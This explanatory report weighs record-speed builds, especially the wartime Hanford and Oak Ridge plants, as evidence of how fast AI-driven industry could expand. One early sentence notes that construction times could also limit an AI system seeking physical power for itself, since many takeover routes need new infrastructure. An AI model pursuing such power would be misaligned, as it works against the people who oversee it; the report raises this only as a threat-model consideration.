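# Record-speed industrial construction and the shortest possible time to build a new facility

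## What a record build can and cannot show

Large industrial facilities usually take years to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the usual construction time for power stations and high-technology factories at one to three years, excluding permit delays. A few facilities have been built several times faster than others of their kind, including the plants that the United States built at Hanford and Oak Ridge during the Second World War to make material for atomic bombs, Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, and the Colossus data centers of the AI company xAI.

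These builds now figure in an argument about AI. If AI systems could quickly and cheaply do all the planning and engineering that people do today, the time needed to build factories, power supplies and data centers might still hold back a rapid industrial expansion. The same limit could apply to an AI system trying to gain physical power for itself. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) points out that many routes to an AI takeover involve new physical infrastructure.

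Opinions differ widely on how fast industry could grow. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy would double its output in well under two years, even with construction delays. An online essay, *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, suggests that human-level AI with robot bodies might raise the growth rate of chip production by only 20 to 30% over the next two or three years. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, argues that ever longer projects will slow the growth of computing power.

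In this argument, record builds are evidence that physics does not require long construction times. If people without advanced AI once built a car factory in under a year, AI-directed crews could presumably do it too, perhaps routinely. Most of the difficulty lies in getting from a single fast build to routine ones.

### The parts of a construction schedule

People use construction-speed terms loosely, so an example helps clarify them. The factory that follows and its numbers are invented.

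A company decides to build a factory and orders the machines the same day. Design and permits take five months. Crews then spend eight months clearing the site and putting up the shell, or bare building. The machines arrive 16 months after the order. Fit-out, which means installing machinery, power, cooling and controls inside the finished shell, takes four months. Commissioning, in which engineers test the installed plant until it runs, takes another two. Ramp-up, which means raising output to the intended rate, takes six more.

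Lead time is the time from the decision to build a facility until it produces at its intended rate. Build time is the part of that period from the start of site work to first operation. For this factory, the lead time is 28 months and the build time is 17 months, from month 5 to month 22.

The critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, and it sets the length of the project. In this factory, it runs through the machines. The shell is finished in month 13, three months before there are machines to install in it. Schedulers call this slack "float", and the US Government Accountability Office defines total float as the time a task can slip before it delays the whole program. Paying to speed up a task with float doesn't make the project finish sooner. Extra crews could finish the shell in five months instead of eight, but the factory would still open in month 22.

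Suppose the supplier needs four months to make the machines and spends the other 12 on earlier customers' orders. Those 12 months are queue time, the time an order waits before the supplier starts on it. Queue time can be much longer than manufacturing time. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* gives two to four years as the wait for a large power transformer, while Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026) puts the manufacturing at about three months. If the invented company pays to move up the queue and gets its machines in month 6, they arrive ten months earlier. The factory opens only three months sooner, in month 19, because the critical path has moved to the permits and the shell.

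Builders generally shorten a critical path in two ways. Crashing means spending more on a task to finish it sooner, for example by adding crews, shifts or machines. Fast-tracking means overlapping tasks that builders normally do in sequence, such as pouring foundations before the designers have finished. The starting point also matters, because a brownfield site already has usable buildings, power or other works and a greenfield site has none.

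### Upper bounds

A record build is a facility built much faster than is usual for its kind. The floor is the shortest time in which builders could complete a given kind of facility under stated conditions, whether or not anyone has done it. If builders finished a facility in *R* months, the floor for that kind of facility under the same conditions is at most *R* months.

A record build is an existence proof, meaning that a single actual case is enough to show that something is possible, though not that it is common or repeatable. Slow cases do not count against it. An owner who gains little by opening early has no reason to pay for speed, so even a hundred slow projects may reflect what their owners wanted and provide little evidence of how fast they could have built.

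A record build does not show how far below *R* the floor lies. It may be well below, since even the record-holder may have lost weeks to a storm or a late delivery. Estimating the floor requires evidence about processes that extra money cannot speed up. Binder lists several, among them the hydration of concrete, the curing of furnace linings and the conditioning of catalysts. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* adds burn-in, the running of new equipment for long enough to expose early faults. Both sides therefore accept that such processes exist, but they disagree about how much of the lead time these processes account for. Some are short compared with a two-year project. Binder, for example, allows two weeks for precast concrete to cure.

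A record also does not show that *R* is typical. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports a finding by Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, that 91.5% of them run over budget, over schedule or both. The average cost overrun is 62%, and a minority of projects have far larger ones. A planner who took a record as the expected time would set unrealistic delivery dates. GAO warns in its guide to schedules against estimating durations this way, as if conditions were ideal.

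*R* also does not carry over to other kinds of facility. A car factory and a chip factory both need concrete, steel and electricians, but they differ in the equipment inside and in how long it takes to work properly once installed. Building the shell of one quickly is decent evidence about how fast the other's shell could be built, but almost none about the fit-out or ramp-up. If those stages are on the critical path, a fast shell does little to shorten the total time.

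A record build establishes a bound on the shortest possible construction time only under the conditions of that build, which might include a government willing to waive its own rules or an owner indifferent to cost. Without one of those conditions, the bound may still be true, but it needs a separate argument.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) makes a related criticism of a different existence proof, the fruit fly. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which some writers take as a hint of how fast self-copying industry might grow. Epoch AI calls the analogy weak evidence on its own and "prone to reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other's favorite comparison with one of its own. Record builds are much better evidence because they are real factories, but they are just as prone to this problem, since one side can cite a car plant built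 quickly and the other a nuclear reactor finished late. The article recommends picking a specific technology, stating what the AI can do, and working out how long the job would take. For a factory, that means going through its critical path.

Several sources can also rely on the same record build. Davidson and Hadshar say that very ambitious factories can go up in less than a year "when people are really trying", and they link to Tesla's Shanghai plant. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the same plant for the fast end of their range, so the two analyses' agreement on this point rests on one factory.

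### Three ways a record misleads

The choice of start and end dates can change a reported time more than the speed of construction does. The owner of the invented factory could truthfully say that it took eight months (the shell), 17 months (the build time) or 22 months (from decision to first operation), though it took 28 months to reach the desired output. The owner could also shorten the build time by starting work later. If crews start on site in month 8 instead of month 5, the shell is ready just as the machines arrive. The build time drops from 17 months to 14, but the factory starts producing no earlier.

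Even careful measurements of build time depend on how the start and finish are defined. Epoch AI tracks large American data centers with satellite images and permits. It dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing or building work, and first operation from the first sign of a live electrical load or of a finished building with its power and cooling equipment in place. Signs of operation are often hard to see from orbit, so by default Epoch AI assumes that first operation comes 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if the power or cooling is still missing by then. About five months of a measured 12-month build may therefore be assumed rather than observed. A third milestone is when the campus first reaches one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant, which can happen while much of the site is unfinished. The companies' own announcements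 vary more. Some call a site operational when it first draws power, others when its computers come online.

A record can also leave out work that others did before the clock started. If the invented company had bought an empty building with a power supply and taken over machines from a customer who canceled, it would have needed only fit-out and commissioning, and could have started operating in six months. That would show that the shortest possible time to equip an existing building with machines from stock is at most six months, but not how long a greenfield factory takes. The inherited part is often the slow part. According to Electrical Contractor, the wait for a large data center's grid connection in the United States grew from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more. A builder who finds a site with a connection therefore skips a wait longer than most construction jobs, but there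 are not enough such sites for a large number of builders to do the same.

Selection is the third trap and the easiest to overlook. Another invented example shows how large its effect can be. In this example, the build times for one kind of facility follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. This shape suits construction reasonably well, because a project can run years late but its build time cannot be negative. The median is 24 months and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.4, so about two-thirds of projects take between 16 and 36 months. All the builders use the same methods and are equally good, so their build times differ only by luck.

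If each project has a probability *p* of finishing within *t* months, the probability that all *n* of them take longer than *t* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to one half gives the median time of the fastest project. With ten projects, *p* is about 6.7%, which corresponds to 1.5 standard deviations below the middle of the bell curve, and *t* is 24 × e^(−0.4 × 1.5), or about 13 months. With 100 projects, *p* is about 0.7% and the fastest takes about 9 months. With 1,000, the fastest takes less than 7 months. The fastest time falls even though nobody in the example has learned to build faster, because more projects mean more chances for one on which nothing goes wrong.

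The nine-month build still shows that a facility can be built that quickly. But a company that planned on nine months would finish late more than 99 times in 100, and the record-holder's next project would have a median build time of 24 months, the same as any other company's.

Luck of this kind is plausible on a real site. In a fast schedule, many tasks run in parallel, and all of them must finish before the next stage can begin. GAO calls the added risk where these tasks meet "merge bias". If ten independent deliveries each have a 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten arrive on time is about 35%.

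The spread in the example is also reasonable. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the data centers Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, a factor of about three. Quartz (2026) reported that five data centers of a gigawatt or more were due to come online that year, and that xAI's Colossus 2 had the shortest projected time, 12 months. Under the invented distribution, the fastest of five equally good builders would beat 12 months about one time in five. The 12-month figure alone therefore cannot establish that xAI has a better method, although this calculation does not show that xAI was lucky.

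The example leaves out effort, which counts in the records' favor. Some owners badly want speed and pay for it, but most do not, so real build times are not random draws. Where a record came from effort, others who make the same effort can hope to repeat it, and the median time for builders in no hurry is a poor guide to what they would achieve. A second fast build by the same team is good evidence that its method produced the speed. So is a list of specific things the builders did differently, provided those things shortened tasks on the critical path.

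### What to ask of each case

How much any record build is worth as evidence, whether at Hanford or at Colossus, depends on the answers to six questions.

1. Which clock? The start might be a decision, a contract, a permit or the first digging, and the end might be a finished roof, a first product or full output.
2. What already existed? Buildings and power connections are the obvious items. A proven design, a trained workforce and machines already on order can save just as much time.
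3. What did the authorities waive? Some waivers remove only a wait for paperwork. Others remove a check that would have caught a fault, or pass a risk to workers and neighbors.
4. What did the owner pay, compared with the price of the same facility at an ordinary pace? An owner that wants one factory can afford a premium that would be ruinous across a thousand.
5. What failed? Rework, accidents and equipment that broke in its first year are all part of the price, and they tend to come to light long after the opening ceremony.
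6. When did output reach its intended rate? A plant that opens in ten months and then runs at a fifth of its capacity for a year has a short build time and a long lead time.

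## Hanford: the first production reactor, 1943 to 1944

The B Reactor, beside the Columbia River in Washington State, was the world's first full-scale nuclear reactor. DuPont, a chemical company, built it for the Manhattan Project, the American program to make an atomic bomb. Inside the reactor, or "pile" as engineers then called it, uranium atoms split and released neutrons. Other uranium atoms absorbed some of the neutrons and turned into plutonium, a bomb material that hardly exists in nature. Workers separated the plutonium from the uranium in a chemical plant several miles away.

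DuPont had almost nothing to copy when it built the B Reactor. The first reactor of any kind, Enrico Fermi's experimental pile in Chicago, started up on December 2, 1942. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hanford, WA*, adapted from the Energy Department's official history, gives the B Reactor's design power as 250 million watts, more than a million times that of the Chicago pile. The B Reactor went critical, meaning its chain reaction became self-sustaining, on September 26, 1944, less than 22 months after Fermi's.

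### When the clock started

Published dates for the start of construction range from June 1943 to February 1944. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* gives June 7, 1943, but does not specify which work began that day. According to the museum's account, crews broke ground for the reactor's water plant on August 27 and started on the pile itself in February 1944. *B Reactor*, a page from the Hanford site's managers, and the National Park Service's *Hanford and the B Reactor* both give October 1943.

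The best-documented start date for the reactor is in October 1943. The Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization that ran the project, recorded in its construction history that surveyors laid out the reactor building on October 9 and staked it for excavation the next day. But in the same history it dated the start of construction at Hanford as a whole to March 1943, and President Roosevelt's approval of the plan to June 1942.

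| Starting point | Date | Months to first criticality (September 26, 1944) | Months to full power (February 1945) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt approves the plan | June 1942 | 27 | 32 |
| Site search begins | December 16, 1942 | 21 | 26 |
| Army approves the site | January 16, 1943 | 20 | 25 |
| Construction begins at Hanford | March 1943 | 18 | 23 |
| ASCE's start date | June 7, 1943 | 16 | 20 |
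| Crews break ground for the water plant | August 27, 1943 | 13 | 18 |
| Surveyors stake out the reactor building | October 10, 1943 | 12 | 16 |
| Work begins on the pile itself | February 1944 | 7–8 | 12 |

Construction took about 18 months from the first work on the site. The lead time was about 26 months if the decision dates from December 1942, when DuPont took the job. The company started on an informal letter of agreement. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* shows that the two sides wrote down the full scope of the work only about nine months later.

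The 12-month figure is fair for the reactor building alone. It leaves out the early work on the water plant, which the reactor needed to run, and the months crews spent building housing.

### Building before the design was finished

Russell Stanton, the DuPont civil engineer in charge of the reactor buildings, reached Hanford in October 1943. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Russell Stanton's Interview*, he recalled that crews began general grading that month, but that the data for the foundations, which went 28 feet down, did not arrive until about early November. He said the build time was short because nobody had the information to build from until then, so the record partly reflects a late start.

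From then on, DuPont fast-tracked the project, with its designers trying to stay just ahead of the crews. The Manhattan District acknowledged that work on some essential parts began before scientists had finished the basic research behind them. The reactor buildings alone needed about 1,200 drawings, not counting revisions.

Buyers also worked from incomplete drawings, ordering scarce and slow-to-deliver items as soon as the design of each was far enough along. They stored whatever came early. DuPont bought steel plate itself, one subcontractor warehoused and cut it, and other firms turned it into finished parts. Early in 1944 DuPont also moved some of its designers to Hanford, where they could approve minor changes without consulting the design office in Delaware.

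A more cautious program would have run a pilot plant first and corrected the design. DuPont's pilot, the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, began producing plutonium only in November 1943, after surveyors had staked out the B Reactor. X-10 was also cooled by air, whereas the B Reactor was cooled by water, and DuPont had no time to build a second pilot to test the water-cooled design.

Some of the tools needed to build the reactor did not yet exist. The core was a 1,200-ton stack of graphite, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and its blocks had to be accurate to about five thousandths of an inch. The raw bars, supplied by makers of industrial electrodes, had a hard crust that had ruined cutting blades at Oak Ridge after two or three blocks. Stanton's crews adapted woodworking machines and worked out how to make blades that lasted. Machining was still far too slow at first,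 so DuPont bought more machines and ran them as an assembly line, each with a fixed setting. Other shops on the site made shielding and concrete pipe.

The structural steel for the reactor building was still three or four weeks away when crews needed a roof, so they built a temporary shelter over their work area and kept working under it. They finished the base and side shields of the pile by mid-May, stacked the graphite and closed the top in about another month, and then spent two months on wiring and piping. They completed the building three weeks after the mid-August target because some handling equipment came late.

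It is hard to say which of these practices mattered most. The Manhattan District wrote that it could not quantify the time or labor that its expedients in the reactor areas had saved. It used them wherever they seemed likely to help. It also reported that the greatest single difficulty in the area that made the uranium fuel was that the design kept changing, a drawback of overlapping design and construction.

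### Land, water and power

General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, approved the site in January 1943. Most residents of the towns of Hanford, White Bluffs and Richland got 90 days' notice to leave. The Army offered them the appraised value of their homes, excluding crops, equipment and improvements, and many went to court for more. Colonel Franklin Matthias, the Army officer in charge, settled out of court because the project could spare money more easily than time, according to *Hanford Takes Shape*, a chapter of the Energy Department's history. The Wanapum people lost access to their home on the river, and the Army first restricted and then ended tribal fishing there.

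The half-million-acre site had few buildings worth keeping, but it already had the utilities that are slowest to build. Main transmission lines between the Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams met at a substation on its western edge, so DuPont had to add a distribution loop but did not have to wait for a new dam. A railroad spur also reached Hanford, and trains brought in about 40,000 carloads of material during construction.

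The Columbia supplied the cooling water, about 30,000 gallons a minute for the B Reactor. Engineers believed that losing the flow for even a few seconds might be disastrous, so they paired the electric pumps with steam-driven ones.

Officials outside the project seldom slowed it down. No nuclear regulator existed to review the design. Stanton said that the Army engineer assigned to follow his work asked only for copies of the reports he was already sending to DuPont's managers. When the project ran short of materials, the official in charge of wartime allocation ordered suppliers to ship to Hanford.

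### A camp for 45,000 workers

Hanford was too remote for workers to commute from existing towns, so housing took precedence over all other construction. Stanton remembered the first six months as a period of recruiting people to build barracks "so they could build some more barracks". The original schedule called for four barracks a week, and the builders soon raised it to ten. Building the camp still drew workers away from the plant, so in January 1944 the project began buying prefabricated huts to free some of them.

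The camp had racially segregated barracks, eight mess halls, a hospital, and a school that grew from about 65 pupils to 1,891 in the 1943–44 school year. Building the camp probably did not delay the reactor much, since crews could not have poured the foundations before the data arrived in November, but it did take labor from the rest of the plant.

According to ASCE, the workforce averaged 22,000 and peaked at about 45,000 in mid-1944. Recruiters interviewed 262,040 people and hired 94,307. The peak was less than half the number hired, so roughly half of the hires must have replaced people who had left. The Manhattan District said early turnover and absenteeism were high enough to threaten the completion date, and blamed unfinished living quarters. It responded with recreation halls, better services and a "stay on the job" campaign, and turnover fell.

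The standard work week rose from 48 hours to 54 in September 1943, and many people worked ten hours or more a day, seven days a week, for three or four months at a time. Skilled workers were the scarcest. The average carpenter or pipe fitter was not good enough for work on the reactor, and everyone who worked on it needed a security clearance. By its own account, the Manhattan District had a better safety record than American industry as a whole, despite the long hours.

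Construction cost $348 million. More than $250 million went on the main plant, which included three reactors, three separation plants and a fuel factory, and about $49 million went on a permanent village at Richland. These totals do not show how much the B Reactor cost by itself or how much building quickly added, and no one had built a production reactor at an ordinary pace for comparison. In the official objectives, producing plutonium in time to meet military needs came first and low cost second.

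### The work that DuPont stopped

Even with that budget, DuPont was short of both labor and final blueprints in the summer of 1943, so it stopped work on the chemical separation plants and concentrated on the B Reactor. At the end of the year, the separation plants were still just two huge excavations.

This did little to delay the first delivery of plutonium, because the separation plants had nothing to process until the reactor had run for weeks and its fuel had cooled. Crews finished the first two main separation buildings by December 1944, and operators removed the first irradiated fuel from the B Reactor on Christmas Day. The bomb laboratory at Los Alamos received its first plutonium on February 2, 1945.

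Waiting also helped with the design of the separation plants. Tests at the Oak Ridge pilot plant showed that the planned chemical, bismuth phosphate, did not suit the last stage of concentrating the plutonium, and that lanthanum fluoride worked well. DuPont still had time to make the change at Hanford because the separation plants, unlike the reactor, had a pilot before their design was final.

DuPont was short of labor, so in October 1944 it borrowed workers from its other two reactors, D and F, to finish separation buildings, which slowed progress on the reactors. A reduction in the plan also eased the shortage. Early layouts had six reactors and four separation plants, but DuPont built three of each.

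### Xenon and the spare tubes

Fermi placed the first piece of uranium fuel in the B Reactor on September 13, 1944, and loading and measurements took two weeks. Just after midnight on September 27, operators raised the power above that of any earlier chain reaction, though only to a fraction of the design level. After about three hours the power began to fall. By the evening of September 28 the reactor had stopped completely. The next morning it started again by itself, climbed to its earlier level and then lost power again.

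The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms from the products of splitting uranium and absorbs neutrons very strongly. As the reactor ran, xenon built up until it absorbed too many neutrons for the chain reaction to continue, an effect engineers call xenon poisoning. With the reactor off, the xenon decayed into other elements and the reaction could resume, which produced more xenon. The decision to skip a second pilot may not have caused the oversight, because a pilot would have revealed the problem only if it had run at high enough power.

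The remedy was to add enough uranium to keep the reaction going despite the xenon, and the B Reactor had room for it. It had 2,004 fuel channels, though the physicists in Chicago had thought about 1,500 would be enough. Stanton recalled that DuPont's first design had 2,004 and that the physicists who reviewed it called the extra 504 unnecessary. He never learned who had kept them in. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History credits DuPont's engineers, who had ignored some scientists' complaints that they were too cautious.

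The extra channels increased the total by a third. Each one needed precisely bored graphite, openings through the shielding at both ends and a tested aluminum tube, which took a lot of scarce skilled work for something the physicists had declared useless. But without them, the builders would have had to either drill new channels into a finished, radioactive reactor or change reactors D and F and wait for one of them. Either would probably have caused months of delay.

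In a normal project, engineers can use a pilot plant to find out how much capacity they need. DuPont had given up that information to save time, so it paid for extra capacity instead. All three reactors had the same spare channels. The extra capacity limited the delay, but the B Reactor still did not reach full power until February 1945, more than four months after it first went critical.

### How far the record carries

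Hanford shows that builders can complete a first-of-a-kind industrial plant about 18 months after site work begins, even if the design is unfinished at the start. The shortest possible time under the same conditions was probably less, because late equipment and a shortage of skilled labor slowed the work, and neither was a physical limit.

DuPont built three reactors at similar speeds, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Surveyors staked out the D Reactor in December 1943 and the F Reactor in February 1944, and the Manhattan District reported that both met their completion dates, in October 1944 and February 1945. D therefore took about 10 months and F about 12, compared with 11 for the B Reactor. According to the museum's account, no work was under way on F as late as July 1944, which would make its construction even faster. However, the three reactors were not independent trials, because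 they shared a design, a camp and a workforce.

The speed did not last at Hanford. When the government later authorized more reactors there, Stanton said, the new manager could not keep to schedules like the wartime ones, and Stanton went back with a small DuPont team to help. He believed nobody had matched those schedules since. He was describing his own work many years later, but the episode suggests that a proven design and an existing site were not enough to repeat the wartime pace. The B Reactor was well built despite the speed, and it ran until 1968 apart from a shutdown between 1946 and 1948.

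The project put off treating the liquid waste from separation until after the war, and operators stored it in underground tanks. According to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Hanford*, the very expensive clean-up was still going on more than seven decades later. Franklin's *B Reactor* lists Hanford among the active sites of Superfund, the federal program for heavily contaminated land. The $348 million does not include the cost of the clean-up.

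The B Reactor's build time is weak evidence of how fast a modern nuclear power station could be built. The reactor made no electricity, so DuPont did not have to install turbines and generators. Its cooling water passed through once, and the hatchery that tested the discharge's effect on fish was set up only after the reactors were complete. A power company today would also need a regulator's approval before starting a reactor. The civil works and assembling the core are closer to modern tasks, and Hanford's crews did both in about 11 months, to tolerances of a few thousandths of an inch.

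## Oak Ridge: four plants built on competing bets, 1943 to 1945

The Manhattan Project built four plants at Oak Ridge, in eastern Tennessee, each using a different process, although three of them served the same purpose. At Hanford, DuPont built three reactors to a single design.

Three of the four plants were built to enrich uranium. Only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two behave identically in chemical reactions, so the plants had to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than 1%. The fourth plant, X-10, was the pilot reactor for Hanford.

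### Choosing without a favorite

According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official Energy Department history, the project's scientific leaders could not pick a front-runner in May 1942 among the plutonium reactor and three ways of enriching uranium: gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the centrifuge. They recommended pushing all four toward full production. General Groves took the same view when he became director that September. He told the reactor scientists that even a wrong decision was better than no decision, and that they should pursue more than one design if none stood out.

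Westinghouse's model centrifuge kept breaking from vibration, and in November the committee overseeing the project canceled work on the centrifuge and sent the other three methods straight to full scale. Within weeks a review group ranked gaseous diffusion first and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant. James Conant, one of the project's senior science administrators, disagreed because he thought only the electromagnetic method might yield enough uranium for a bomb in 1944. President Roosevelt approved a compromise in December.

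These rankings were poor guides to how the methods would perform. Funding only the review group's favorite would have left the project with no enriched uranium until 1945. The centrifuge, which ranked last, eventually replaced gaseous diffusion because it was more efficient. Thermal diffusion, a fourth enrichment method that officials had passed over as too slow, was running at Oak Ridge by September 1944.

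| Plant | Ground broken | First operation | First useful output | Months from ground-breaking to useful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-10 (pilot reactor) | February 1943 | November 4, 1943 | April 1944 | 14 |
| Y-12 (electromagnetic) | February 18, 1943 | October 1943, in failed trial runs | February 1944 | 12 |
| K-25 (gaseous diffusion) | September 1943 (main building) | February 1945 | Spring 1945 | about 19 |
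| S-50 (thermal diffusion) | July 9, 1944 | September 16, 1944 | February 1945 | 7 |

Some of these dates mark output that was useful only in a limited sense. In February 1944, Y-12 produced enough for laboratory samples but far too little for a bomb.

### X-10, the pilot reactor

Like the B Reactor, X-10 was a block of graphite with channels for uranium fuel. Workers pushed fresh uranium slugs in at the front, and the used ones fell out at the back into a bucket under water. After several weeks, the used slugs went by underground canal to a small chemical plant, where operators extracted the plutonium by remote control.

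DuPont broke ground on the X-10 reactor in February 1943. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Oak Ridge, TN* dates the reactor's completion to late October, about nine months later, and its first chain reaction to November 4. Los Alamos got its first sample of X-10 plutonium five months after that, in April 1944, according to *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (2021).

Hanford's chemical plants were enlarged versions of the one at X-10, but the pilot may have helped the bomb's designers more than it helped Hanford's builders. Measurements of X-10's plutonium confirmed that reactor-made plutonium contained too much of an unwanted isotope, plutonium-240, for the simple gun-type bomb that Los Alamos was planning, and the laboratory gave up that design in July 1944. Without X-10, the designers might not have learned of the problem until Hanford's first plutonium arrived more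 than six months later.

### Y-12's first magnets

Y-12 used calutrons, machines that Ernest Lawrence had developed at the University of California. A calutron sends electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends their path. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more tightly, so a pocket placed in their path collects them. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Y-12 Plant* calls this the most developed method at the start of the project. Each machine separated very little, so the engineers arranged 96 of them around an oval of magnets 122 feet long, which they called a racetrack. "Alpha" racetracks enriched the uranium partway, and smaller "Beta" racetracks finished the enrichment.

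In January 1943, Groves stunned the contractors by demanding a working racetrack by July 1. The builder, Stone & Webster, broke ground on February 18, a month before the engineers settled the design. Soon the crews were building faster than the designers could supply blueprints. By summer, the startup target was November 1, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Construction of Building 9201-1 (Alpha 1)*.

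The first racetrack was in place that autumn, and the company that would run the plant hired and trained almost 5,000 people. During trial runs, vacuum tanks leaked and the magnets pulled them out of line. Welds and electrical circuits failed. The most serious fault was in the magnet coils, which short-circuited because of rust and sediment in their cooling oil. Groves shut the racetrack down on December 15, and the coils went back to their manufacturer.

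The second racetrack started in mid-January 1944 and did little better. By the end of February it had produced about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12% uranium-235. The first four Alpha racetracks did not run together until April, four months late. The first Beta building opened in March, but its beams of atoms separated so badly that the engineers had to redesign the equipment completely.

Y-12 became dependable only in the following winter, nearly two years after ground-breaking. From January to June 1945 it made about six kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a month, according to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, a technical history that covers the calutron's American origins. The workforce eventually exceeded 22,000, working around the clock in three shifts.

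Gosling attributes Y-12's early failures to the lack of a pilot plant, and a pilot probably would have exposed the dirty oil and bad welds. Skipping it was probably still quicker, because the X-10 pilot plant took nine months to build and Y-12's first four racetracks were four months late. The comparison is rough, and a small pilot running alongside construction might have been better than skipping the pilot or waiting for one.

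### Silver and electricity

Y-12's magnets needed an enormous amount of copper, which was scarce in wartime. Silver conducts electricity slightly better, and the US Treasury had a great deal of it, so the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of bullion for the coils and for the heavy conductors that ran around the tops of the racetracks.

The Treasury eventually got back nearly all the silver it had lent. An online encyclopedia article, *Y-12 National Security Complex*, values the silver at more than $300 million and puts the loss at under 0.036%, or about five tons. The loan didn't solve the shortages of electronic tubes, generators and regulators, which Gosling considers the most serious threat to the deadline.

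Oak Ridge drew much of its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that already had dams and power stations in the region. Groves put the full-scale plutonium plant at Hanford partly because Oak Ridge, with X-10 on the site, had too little generating power left for another major plant. K-25 got its own power house, then the largest steam-electric plant in the world.

Gosling's figure for Oak Ridge's power use at the end of the war, one-seventh of all the power produced in the country, is almost certainly too high. A seventh of American output in 1945 would have been more than three gigawatts, more than the whole Tennessee Valley system could generate.

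### K-25 and the missing barrier

Gaseous diffusion starts with uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine that turns to gas when warm. Pumps push the gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes, and the molecules containing uranium-235 get through slightly more often. One pass raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%, so doubling the ratio takes about 160 passes. Reaching nearly pure uranium-235 takes about 3,000 passes, according to the roadside marker text in the Historical Marker Project's *K-25 the Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. K-25 had to hold the equipment for all these passes, which is why the U-shaped building was half a mile long.

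Site preparation for the power house began in June 1943 and work on the main building in September. At that point nobody could make a good enough barrier, which had to be porous, strong and suited to production in huge quantities. In late summer 1943 the planners cut the upper part of K-25's cascade, or chain of stages, so that the plant would enrich uranium to about 50% and leave further enrichment to Y-12.

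Groves ordered a crash program on the barrier, but the problem dragged on into the summer of 1944. The British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, gave up on it. Construction continued, with more than 25,000 people working on the building at the peak. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* puts the number of plant employees at 12,000. That winter, once the barriers were installed, engineers ran the final leak tests. The plant began operating in February 1945, about 17 months after work started on the main building. The heritage group EECAP's *Oak Ridge Gaseous Diffusion Plant* dates full operation to August.

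Starting K-25 without a usable barrier saved most of a year. If the builders had waited for one before breaking ground, the same 17 months would have taken them to late 1945 or beyond, after the war was over. By starting early, Groves risked ending up with a half-mile building and nothing to put in it. Fast-tracking at Hanford was less risky because DuPont's designers were working out details of a reactor that physicists were confident would run, while K-25 lacked the part that did the separating.

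### S-50 in ten weeks

Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had developed thermal diffusion outside the Manhattan Project. His apparatus was a tall column of nested pipes with no moving parts. Liquid uranium hexafluoride filled a gap a hundredth of an inch wide between two of the pipes. Steam heated the gap's inner wall and water cooled the outer one. Uranium-235 collected near the hot wall, and convection carried it to the top.

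Officials had considered thermal diffusion in early 1943 and estimated that a plant for fully enriched uranium would take 18 months and $75 million, and would not reach full production until 1946. In April 1944, with Y-12 and K-25 both in trouble, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, proposed using thermal diffusion only to enrich uranium very slightly and letting Y-12 do the rest. Groves approved a thermal diffusion plant on June 24. Crews broke ground on July 9, and the first section was running on September 16.

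This was possible partly because Abelson already had a pilot plant under construction at the Philadelphia Navy Yard, with about 100 columns in a single rack. Groves's contractor, the H. K. Ferguson Company, collected the blueprints and copied the rack 21 times, for 2,142 columns. The boilers would normally have taken the longest to build, but S-50 could use steam from K-25's power house, which was nearly finished while K-25 itself was not.

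The design was harder to manufacture than it looks. The inner pipes had to be accurate to within 0.0003 inches, and only two of the 23 companies the project approached took on the work.

The National Park Service's *S-50 Liquid Thermal Diffusion Plant* gives the plant's construction time as 69 days, but only about a third of it was complete by then. All the racks were in place in January 1945, and the whole plant was operating in March. The Department of Energy's *Thermal Diffusion* shows monthly output rising from 10.5 pounds in October 1944, the plant's first full month, to 3,158 pounds in February 1945 and 12,730 pounds in June. Leaking pipes caused much of the delay.

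Gosling writes that Groves gave Ferguson 90 days from September 27 to bring the plant into operation, but the first rack had already started by then. June 27, three days after Groves approved the plant, would make sense.

The haste also made S-50 more dangerous. The National Park Service notes that it had a higher accident rate than the other plants, possibly because builders and operators often worked in the same areas. Nobody died in these accidents at Oak Ridge, but on September 2 a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded at the Philadelphia pilot plant where S-50's operators were training, killing two men. Investigators blamed the use of nickel-lined steel cylinders instead of solid nickel ones, which were unavailable because the Army had taken over the nickel supply.

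### From rivals to a production line

The three enrichment plants began as alternatives, but none of them could have made enough bomb-grade uranium by the summer of 1945 on its own. Connecting them rescued the effort. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Oak Ridge site for Groves, worked out a feed schedule that changed as each plant improved. At first, S-50's output went to Y-12. From March or April 1945 (accounts differ), it went to K-25, and K-25's output went to Y-12.

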